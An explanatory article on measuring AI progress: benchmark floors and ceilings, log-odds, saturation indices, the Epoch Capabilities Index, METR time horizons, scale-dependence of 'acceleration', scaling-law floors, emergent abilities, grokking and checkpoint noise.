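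Scores of zero have no logarithm, and dropping them removes the models that show how low the series started. A common alternative is to add a small constant to every score before taking logarithms, but the choice of constant can determine the result. For the scores 0, 1 and 10, adding 1 makes the base-10 logarithms rise by 0.30 and then by 0.74, so growth seems to speed up. Adding 0.01 makes them rise by 2.0 and then by 1.0, so growth seems to slow down.

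It's better to design the test to avoid scores of zero. Kwa and colleagues wrote their 66 very short tasks so that they could measure models from before 2023. If a model has already scored zero, the analyst can use the number of questions to work out how high its true success rate could be. A model that answers none of 100 questions correctly could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%. A method that uses the counts of right and wrong answers can include that model without assigning it an arbitrary logarithm.

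## Floors, ceilings and the choice of scale

Logarithms suit scores with no upper limit, such as time horizons. Most benchmarks report a percentage, and near 0% or 100% a large change in ability barely changes the score. For example, Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2 would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They also note that OpenAI's o1 and o3 would probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense.

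The real limits on a score are often narrower than 0% and 100%. On MMLU, a model that guesses among the four options gets about 25%. According to Lee, around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The gain shrank from 42.5 points to 3.8, which looks like a stall. But from roughly 2023 to 2025, the best time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to nearly two hours.

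### Log-odds

Log-odds stretch a percentage scale near its ends. If p is the proportion of correct answers, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Score | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 0.11 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.20 |
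| 98% | 49 | 3.89 |
| 99% | 99 | 4.60 |

A rise from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the log-odds, and a rise from 90% to 98% adds 1.69, about four times as much. The second rise is smaller in percentage points (8 against 10), but it removes four-fifths of the remaining errors.

Log-odds turn a logistic curve with limits of 0% and 100% into a straight line. The scores in the logistic example from the first section are 1.2%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 98.8%, and their log-odds rise by 2.20 at every step. The next score would be 99.9%. On a test with 100 questions, that is about one more correct answer, but the gain in log-odds is the same as from 10% to 50%.

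Log-odds also magnify noise near 0% and 100%. On a 100-question benchmark, one extra correct answer that moves a model from 98% to 99% raises its log-odds by 0.70, which is more than the ten extra answers between 50% and 60% do. The standard error of the log-odds is roughly 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which for 100 questions is 0.20 at 50% and 0.71 at 98%. In log-odds, the rise from 90% to 98% is therefore about four times as large as the rise from 50% to 60%, but it is only about 2.2 times the standard error of the difference, compared with 1.4 for the smaller rise. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so an analyst has to leave it out or adjust it.

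If a benchmark has a floor f and a ceiling c other than 0% and 100%, the log-odds formula for a score s becomes ln((s − f)/(c − s)). The gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1 on MMLU is 0.37 in ordinary log-odds, but 0.92 with a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 93%. The result depends heavily on the ceiling, which analysts rarely know exactly. With the same floor, a ceiling of 95% gives 0.64 and a ceiling of 91% gives 1.8.

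### Measuring saturation

A benchmark can stop separating the best models before any of them reaches its ceiling. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the maximum the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but their scores are not close to the maximum, it calls the benchmark stagnated, because the benchmark could still separate better models. Matching human performance does not count as saturation, since a benchmark may still separate models above that level.

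Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows. Akhtar and colleagues classify a value of at least 0.7 as high and one of at least 0.9 as very high.

They drew most of their sample from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. These reports named 190 benchmarks. The researchers kept text-only ones with good records that at least five reports had used, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. Of these, 29 had a high or very high index, 14 of them very high.

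Those counts depend on an unusual feature of the index, which divides the variance by √n, where n is the number of questions, so that test size does not dominate the result. An ordinary standard error divides the variance by n. Suppose the best model scores 90% on 400 questions and the fifth scores 84%. The index is 0.73, which counts as high saturation. But the ordinary standard error of the difference is 2.4 points, so the 6-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors and significant at the 5% level. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still separate their leading models.

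The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation at low scores. Scores of 16% and 10% give the same index value, 0.73, as scores of 90% and 84%, because the formula treats right and wrong answers symmetrically. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, and acknowledge that a tight cluster of low scores does not mean models have solved the task.

Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks (54.5% of those more than five years old and 42.9% of those under two), but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, though the sample included only eight private benchmarks, so the study could have missed a sizeable effect. Larger tests had lower index values, partly because the formula gives them smaller standard errors.

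### How the ECI puts benchmarks on one scale

When one benchmark saturates, a harder one can take over, provided that enough models have taken both. Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index for this purpose. Their equation is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and σ is the logistic function from the time-horizon formula. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope α_b is large if the benchmark's questions are similar in difficulty, because a small gain in capability then brings many of them within reach at once.

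Taking the log-odds of both sides leaves α_b(C_m − D_b), so each benchmark follows its own straight line on the log-odds scale. The table shows two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 1, with difficulties of 0 and 3.

| Capability | Score on the easier benchmark | Score on the harder benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 12% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 98% |

Capability rises by 3 in every row. Scores on the easier benchmark reflect most of the first gain and almost none of the last, while scores on the harder one clearly reflect the last two. Results from models tested on both benchmarks determine the difference in difficulty between them, so models tested on only one can be compared on the same scale.

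Ho and colleagues fitted the equation by least squares to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume that newer models are better.

The scores alone don't determine the unit or the zero of the capability scale. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does adding the same number to every capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues therefore set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. The ratio between them isn't meaningful, because a different choice of zero would change it.

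Floors and ceilings still affect the estimates. Ho and colleagues think they have overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, on which most models score close to zero, so the scores give little information about where the curve rises. The basic equation also assumes limits of 0% and 100%. On a test with a true ceiling of 93%, even an extremely capable model would have log-odds of only 2.6, as if its capability only modestly exceeded the test's difficulty, so harder benchmarks are needed to estimate how capable it is.

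### The time-horizon equation

METR's formula, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), has nearly the same form as Epoch's, with log h, the logarithm of the time horizon, in place of capability and log t, the logarithm of the time people need, in place of difficulty. METR gets difficulty from human times, whereas Epoch estimates it from the AI scores. The slope β is also specific to the model being tested rather than to the benchmark.

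Rearranging the equation gives the horizon for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h·(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is h·(1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If β is 0.6, it is about a tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 is close to the second case, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. The same curve would give it a 99% horizon of only about 20 seconds, so extrapolating to very high reliability is risky when the curve is this shallow.

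A few failures on very short tasks can flatten the whole curve, because the fitting procedure chooses the values of h and β that maximize the likelihood of the observed successes and failures. A failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9 if the curve gives the model a 99.9% chance of success, but by only 0.7 if it gives a 50% chance.

At the other end, the suite that METR used from January 2026 had no task longer than 30 hours, so there were few failures on long tasks to pull the curve down. A flatter curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, which made the curve steeper. Although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

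METR's March 2026 correction involved the same mechanism. The old fitting procedure penalized steep slopes. This tended to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models and lower those of the weakest, which made the trend slightly too steep.

### Estimates at the edge of the task suite

METR tried about a dozen other ways of relating success to task length, including a single slope for all models, a 99.5% cap on the success rate for even the easiest tasks, and rolling averages that assume no particular curve. The reasonable choices changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of them lowered the 50% figure. The single slope gave the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise.

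The choice of tasks matters more. About 15% of the tasks are public, and using only the private ones cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by 5–10%. Nearly all of the difference came from a few research engineering tasks, on which Opus 4.6 succeeded 86–100% of the time and its predecessor, Opus 4.5, at most half the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

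These few tasks can change the apparent pace of progress. The previous leader, GPT-5.2, had a horizon of roughly six hours. If its horizon on the private tasks is similar, Opus 4.6's gain over it shrinks from a doubling to about 20%. Both gains are consistent with METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

Errors in the human times bias the estimates in the same direction. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be overestimates, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task reduced recent models' 50% horizons by 10–15%. A simulation that added more noise and extrapolated back to zero noise suggested a reduction of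 25–40% for Opus 4.6, though METR warns that this figure is very uncertain. The simulated correction made little difference to models before Opus 4.5, so applying it would flatten the trend.

Scores on a percentage benchmark bunch together when it runs out of hard questions. Lee explains that when a time-horizon suite runs out of long tasks, the confidence intervals widen instead. METR's Joel Becker told him that adding or removing one task could change Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. METR later estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval overlaps so much with Opus 4.6's that we can't tell from the two estimates how much better the newer model is.

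Kinniment and colleagues extended the range in an update published in November 2026. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is longer than any task in the January suite. The lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates, and measuring them directly would be expensive. Lee calculates that paying one programmer to complete a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

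The new suite also has a floor. In one task, models had to design new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of these evaluations useful. A result of zero for every model shows that the task is beyond them, but not whether any model is improving at it.

### The argument that acceleration has no meaning

Better tests can move the floor and the ceiling, but they don't settle what distance on the scale means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure shows how much better one AI system is than another. Applied to acceleration, the argument has five steps:

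1. Ability accelerates only if later gains are larger than earlier gains over the same length of time.
2. Test results show which of two models is more able, but not the size of the gap.
3. If only the order is known, any rescaling that preserves the order describes ability equally well.
4. Such a rescaling can turn an accelerating series into a steady or slowing one.
5. Whether ability is accelerating therefore depends on the choice of scale.

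The claim about rescaling is a mathematical fact. The table applies two order-preserving formulas to the first four scores of the doubling series.

| Scale | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1, 2, 4 |
| log₂ y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| −8/y | −8 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 4, 2, 1 |

The same four models can appear to be speeding up, progressing steadily or slowing down, depending on the scale used. Common scoring rules can also change the apparent trend. All-or-nothing scoring, for example, can make steady gains on the parts of a problem look sudden.

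The argument depends mainly on the claim that test results only rank the test-takers. Lewis supports this with an example from school exams. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths, but concluding that they are 50% better would be absurd. Some measurements give more than a ranking, and the kind of scale determines which claims make sense.

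| What the scale establishes | Rescaling that changes nothing real | Example | What can be compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Any formula that preserves the order | Exam ranks | Which is higher |
| Order and distances | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Degrees Celsius | Sizes of gains |
| Order, distances and a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Minutes | Sizes of gains, ratios and doubling times |

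Lewis points out that the ECI's distances come from the assumed logistic curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 27% to 88% as three. Another S-shaped curve might fit the scores equally well and give different distances.

Lewis considers that choice fairly minor, because the broad rise would look much the same. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores again establish only an order. Benchmark writers also design tests to separate current models, so a change in the tests could look like a change in the models. If progress were slowing while new benchmarks covered increasingly narrow ranges of ability, their steep slopes could hide the slowdown unless the assumed curve was exactly right.

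### Scales tied to human time

One reply is that human working time is not an arbitrary scale. It has a true zero, and converting minutes to hours leaves every doubling time unchanged. If the length of task that models can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four, progress has sped up on a scale that has meaning outside AI testing.

Hours are still not a measure of ability. Opus 4.5's horizon was about five hours, and Opus 4.6's was about seven hours longer. Lewis notes that if every hour represented the same amount of ability, this one update would outweigh all previous progress in AI. Measuring ability by the logarithm of the horizon avoids that result, but constant doubling then counts as steady progress instead of acceleration. Choosing a unit does not show which reading is right. The logarithm does not measure difficulty evenly either, given the nearly flat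 stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

A scale in hours also depends on who does the timed work and which tasks they do. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers were few and unrepresentative, and that many tasks were unrealistic.

Uniformly slow testers would not change the doubling time, but the choice of tasks might. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on real research work inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This compares measured results with projections over only a few months, so it is not a direct comparison of two measured trends. Still, two scales in the same unit can give different growth rates, so a claim about acceleration in human time should name the tasks as well as the unit.

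### Fixed models and agreement between scales

Distances on the ECI scale are partly a convention, but claims based on them can still be tested against evidence. Under the fitted equation, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer on benchmark b by e^(α_b). If the ECI rises faster, the odds should therefore grow faster across many benchmarks at once. Analysts can check this as long as they don't change the equation after seeing the results. Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether their method would detect an acceleration.

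The equation fits existing scores reasonably well, with an average R² of 0.71 between predicted and actual results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores. But Claude models did systematically better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The progress of a developer that concentrated on programming could therefore seem to speed up or slow down as the mix of benchmarks changed.

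Another reply relies on agreement between measures. Ho and colleagues related their capability estimates to METR's results and obtained

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

with an R² of 0.85. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was only 0.62. If the formula held exactly, any bend in one trend would appear in the other. Their estimate of 0.55 capability units a year implies that horizons grow about 7.6-fold a year, doubling roughly every four months.

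Such agreement is evidence that a bend does not come from a quirk in one organisation's method. It doesn't show which scale measures ability, because an analyst could rescale both measures together and straighten both bends. The two measures may also share a distortion. Both the ECI and the time horizon join easier tests to harder ones, and Lewis suggests that the apparent acceleration in both around 2024 could come from how the tests separate models, not from faster progress. A convincing check would need a measure whose tests did not change in this way around that date.

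The argument about scales is strongest against claims that "ability" is accelerating when they specify no scale. It has less force against a claim that a particular doubling time has fallen, because the truth of that claim doesn't depend on what ability is. Some comparisons don't depend on the scale at all. If one developer took 12 months to raise its score on a test from 40% to 60% and a rival made the same gain in six, the rival was faster over that range on any scale that keeps scores in the same order.

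Rescaling also preserves exact ties, so no such formula can straighten the late-jump series. Its seven equal scores stay equal, and the eighth stays above them. On a real benchmark, however, seven equal scores may all be zeros, and the models may still have improved at every step.

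## Sudden gains across training checkpoints

During a training run, developers record the model's loss as well as its task scores, so they can look for improvement even when the task scores stay the same. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. Loss usually falls smoothly during training, but scores on a particular task can stay flat for a long time and then jump.

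### Why a loss curve has a floor

Over a wide range, loss follows a power law with a constant added:

L = E + A/x^a

Here x is the amount of training data, the number of parameters or the computing power. No model can reach zero loss on ordinary text, because most sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. E is the loss due to this uncertainty, and A/x^a is the excess loss. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) links the power law to two mechanisms: more data reduce random error in what a model learns, and more resources let it represent finer distinctions. The power law covers only the middle of the curve, because the loss stays on a plateau when there is very little data and flattens out at E when there is a great deal.

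The table shows an invented example with E = 2, A = 4 and a = 0.5.

| x | Loss | Excess loss | Log-log slope of the loss to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | −0.29 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | −0.21 |
| 16 | 3 | 1 | −0.13 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.08 |
| 256 | 2.25 | 0.25 | |

On a log-log chart, the excess loss is a straight line with slope −0.5, but the total loss curves and flattens. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the total loss gives an exponent of 0.18 instead of 0.5, even though its R² is 0.94. At x = 1,024, the fitted line predicts a loss of 1.60, which is below the floor. The true formula gives 2.13.

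The same bias occurs in real data. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted curves to the losses of six Pythia models of different sizes, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor made the exponent almost half as large and the mean squared error of the fit nearly ten times as large.

Subtracting a guessed floor is risky too. In the invented example, a guess 10% too low gives an exponent of 0.40, and one 10% too high gives 0.75. *Skaling* (2026) avoids the guess by fitting the differences in loss between pairs of training runs, since the floor cancels out. In the table, the successive differences are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. They halve each time x quadruples, which gives the correct exponent of 0.5 without a value for E.

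A wrong floor can distort a comparison between two curves less than it distorts the exponents themselves. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) studied models trained on text and images, and found that lowering the assumed floors lowered every fitted exponent. But for models with a separate image-processing component, the exponent on combined text and images was still twice the exponent on text alone, even with floors close to zero.

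Late in training, the floor makes up most of the loss. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* also refitted data from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments, which varied model size and the amount of training text, and obtained a floor of 1.82. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the fitted formula gives a loss of 1.97, and the floor accounts for 92% of it. Halving the excess above the floor would lower the loss by only 4%, so a model can improve a lot while its loss curve looks nearly flat.

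These formulas usually describe completed training runs. A checkpoint halfway through a long run differs from the end of a run half as long because the learning rate is still high. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) therefore trained 28 small models separately for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, ending each learning-rate schedule at that model's final token.

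### When every token has to be right

Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^20.

| Per-token accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.98 | 0.4 | 67% |

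From 0.80 onward, per-token accuracy rises by 10, 5 and then 3 points, while the task score rises by 11, 24 and 31. If these were successive checkpoints, progress would appear to be slowing when measured by per-token accuracy and speeding up when measured by task score.

A small test usually hides the early gains. At a per-token accuracy of 0.70, a model has a 92% chance of scoring zero on a 100-problem test. An evaluator would need about 3,750 problems for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. Scoring individual tokens takes far fewer problems because each answer then provides 20 results instead of one.

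### Emergent abilities and the metric argument

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. By this definition, extrapolating from the smaller models could not predict the ability. The definition compares models of different sizes, but all-or-nothing scoring affects comparisons across checkpoints in the same way.

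Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score produces many of these jumps. In one of three tests of this idea, they asked four models from the GPT-3 family to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Exact-match accuracy jumped for the larger models. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, scores for the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. By generating more test problems, they also found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

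Their second test used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden gains. For example, they gave a model credit only if it classified every handwritten digit in a set correctly.

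They also raised a multiple-comparisons problem. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, BIG-Bench allows nearly 90,000 combinations, so a search for jumps would probably find some by chance.

The three tests show that scoring can create a jump, but they don't rule out other causes, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have emergent abilities. A jump caused by scoring can also matter in practice. A program with one wrong token may not run, so someone who needs working programs has good reason to care about exact match, though the smoother score is more useful for forecasting when those programs will start to work.

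### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Du and colleagues looked for jumps within training runs. They trained three models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted scores on 12 tests against loss. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. The other four were two sets of exam questions (MMLU and C-Eval) and two sets of maths problems. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

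Smoother measures did not remove this threshold on the two exam tests. The probability the models gave the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but Du and colleagues point out that this can happen without a model knowing any more answers. On a four-option question, a model that is certain of a wrong answer scores 2, and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75. The early improvement took the models no further than 0.75, so they had only become less confident in wrong answers.

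Du and colleagues found that scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The flat stretch before the threshold still weakens a trend test. The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.80 on MMLU, compared with −0.996 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their data and tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so other developers cannot use it as a general warning level.

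Luck during training can also cause jumps. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using hundreds of random seeds for each design to vary the starting parameters and the order of the data. At many sizes the runs formed two clusters, one of models that could add numbers longer than those in training and one of models that mostly failed. The most common result jumped at a certain size, but the average over all seeds rose much more gradually. The two clusters remained when the researchers scored each answer on a continuous measure, the loss on its worst token.

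The same pattern appeared in a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, when its last attention layer and output layer were reset 80 times and the model was trained further. With 5% exam questions in the training data, most runs scored near zero because they did not follow the answer format. With 10%, the scores formed two clusters, which also appeared in the loss (p < 0.001). With more than 20%, every run scored around or above the 25% expected from guessing. Resetting part of a model takes much less compute than training it from scratch, but it may not reproduce how much complete runs differ.

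Repeating training runs at each model size can reveal a gradual trend that single runs miss. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive model sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 32% chance of two failures followed by a success, which looks like a sudden jump at the largest size. With ten runs at each size, the expected gap in success rate between the smallest and largest models is 60 percentage points, more than three times its standard error of 18. Few developers can afford ten runs of their largest model, so this method mostly suits small models.

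Other jumps have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the usual design of language models, can solve only if it has a minimum number of layers. This requirement could produce a jump between a small model and a larger one on any reasonable score. It can't explain a jump between checkpoints of the same model, because the number of layers doesn't normally change during training.

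A broken power law describes a real change in how fast the underlying error falls. Its exponent changes from a to b at a break, x = d, so the excess loss is A/x^a before the break and A·d^(b − a)/x^b after it. If the exponent rises from 0.1 to 0.5 at x = 100, the excess loss at x = 10,000 is 10% of its value at the break, whereas extrapolating with the early exponent would give 63%. More precise data from before the break would not correct that forecast. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that such breaks may cause some emergent abilities while scoring causes others.

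### Grokking

Grokking is an abrupt improvement on unseen examples long after a network has learned its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found it in small networks trained on invented mathematical tasks, where scores on unseen examples rose from chance to perfect. Smaller training sets required longer training.

A standard example is a network trained on addition modulo 113, where guessing is right about 0.9% of the time. The network soon answers every training example correctly, but its test accuracy stays near chance for many steps. An analyst who stopped during this plateau would have a flat series of test scores, and neither the rank test nor the t-test would find a trend. Switching to a finer score such as test loss is not enough, because the loss also stays high.

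Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found signs of progress by looking inside the network. The trained network represents numbers as waves of a few key frequencies and combines them with trigonometric formulas. Nanda and colleagues used those frequencies to define two measures:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the network's output keeps only the key frequencies. It falls as the general method begins to work.
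- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output loses only the key frequencies. It rises as the network relies less on memorized answers.

Both measures moved before test performance improved. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), test performance rises abruptly during a later cleanup, when interference from the memorized answers no longer overwhelms the general method. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the cleanup to weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's parameters during training and so removes the unneeded frequencies.

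Other internal measures give less warning. *ILDR* (2026) notes that the overall size of the parameters usually changes at or after the rise, too late to be useful. Measures of the parameter matrices' complexity give only a little advance notice.

Restricted and excluded loss are seriously limited as warnings because Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to identify the key frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that researchers typically derive progress measures this way and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) proposes measures that don't require analyzing the particular task, though they are harder to interpret. A fair test of any such measure would fix the alarm rule in advance and apply it to new runs, including some that never improve. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) sets such a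 rule. Its alarm requires a geometric measure to exceed both ten times its starting level and a fixed minimum. The minimum prevents false alarms when the starting level is near zero.

Grokking also occurs outside invented mathematics. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports producing it with images, language and molecules, and eliminating it from mathematical tasks, so the long plateau depends on how researchers train the network. Large language models don't usually memorize their whole training set, but Du and colleagues suggest that they may fit some patterns, such as addition, long before the rest. Scores on one skill could therefore rise late even while the overall loss falls smoothly.

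### Predicting task scores from loss

A model can gain a new skill with little change in its average loss. If the skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in 1,000, the average falls by only 0.002. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that language consists of many small subtasks, which models learn one by one. The many small drops in loss would then add up to a curve that looks smooth, but the score on a test that needs several of these subtasks at once could still rise suddenly.

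Researchers often forecast task scores in two stages, first predicting a larger model's loss and then converting it into a score. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked the second stage on 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend or rose suddenly.

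Small changes in method could also change the result. Two studies trained models on the same text and tested them on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, but scores followed a clean trend in one and changed direction in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses, while the other covered a wider range and showed a clearer trend. Lourie and colleagues used existing data from two projects, which may share biases. They also think better methods could make prediction more reliable. The 39% therefore describes only the tasks and models they examined.

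*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that models built in different ways frequently depart from it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its past accuracy and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves, but a method can have a low average error and still miss the rare sudden jump.

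### Noise between checkpoints

*Signal and Noise* reports that the scores of models with a billion parameters ranged over 1.7 points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, during their last 30 checkpoints. If the variation is random and normally distributed, its standard deviation is about 0.4 points, so a gain of less than about 1.2 points between two checkpoints could be noise.

The paper defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores at its final checkpoints, divided by their average. The signal is the gap between the best and worst scores in a group of similar-sized models, divided by the group's average score. A high ratio of signal to noise means the benchmark separates the models well. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models' scores correctly predicted which of two training datasets would be better for a larger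 model. Noise alone correlated at 0.65 with the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's score.

Finer scoring often raises the ratio. The paper replaced each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct answer, adjusted for the answer's length.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Forecast error, usual score | Forecast error, bits per byte |
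|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 38.6% | 5.9% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 11.9% | 1.9% |
| MBPP (programming) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 23.6% | 1.0% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 7.6% | 27.8% |

The gains are largest on maths and programming, where small models almost never produce a complete correct answer. The forecast error fell on 73% of benchmarks but more than tripled on SQuAD. A model can assign a higher probability to the reference answer and still write a wrong one, so an improvement in bits per byte shows progress towards the task but doesn't show that the model can do it.

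### How smoothing delays detection

Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise. *Signal and Noise* found that it helped predict from unfinished runs which model would end up better. However, averaging also delays the full effect of a jump. If a score jumps from 10 to 80 and stays there, the average of the latest ten checkpoints is 17 at the first checkpoint after the jump, 45 (halfway) at the fifth, and 80 only at the tenth.

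An exponential moving average gives the newest score a fixed weight and the previous average the rest. With a weight of 0.1, the average takes seven checkpoints to show half of a jump and 22 to show 90%. At Pythia's later spacing of 1,000 steps, 22 checkpoints span about 22,000 steps, or 15% of the run. Smoothing can also distort the start of a curve. Du and colleagues suspect this is one reason the early scores of one of Meta's LLaMA models did not fit the pattern of the others.

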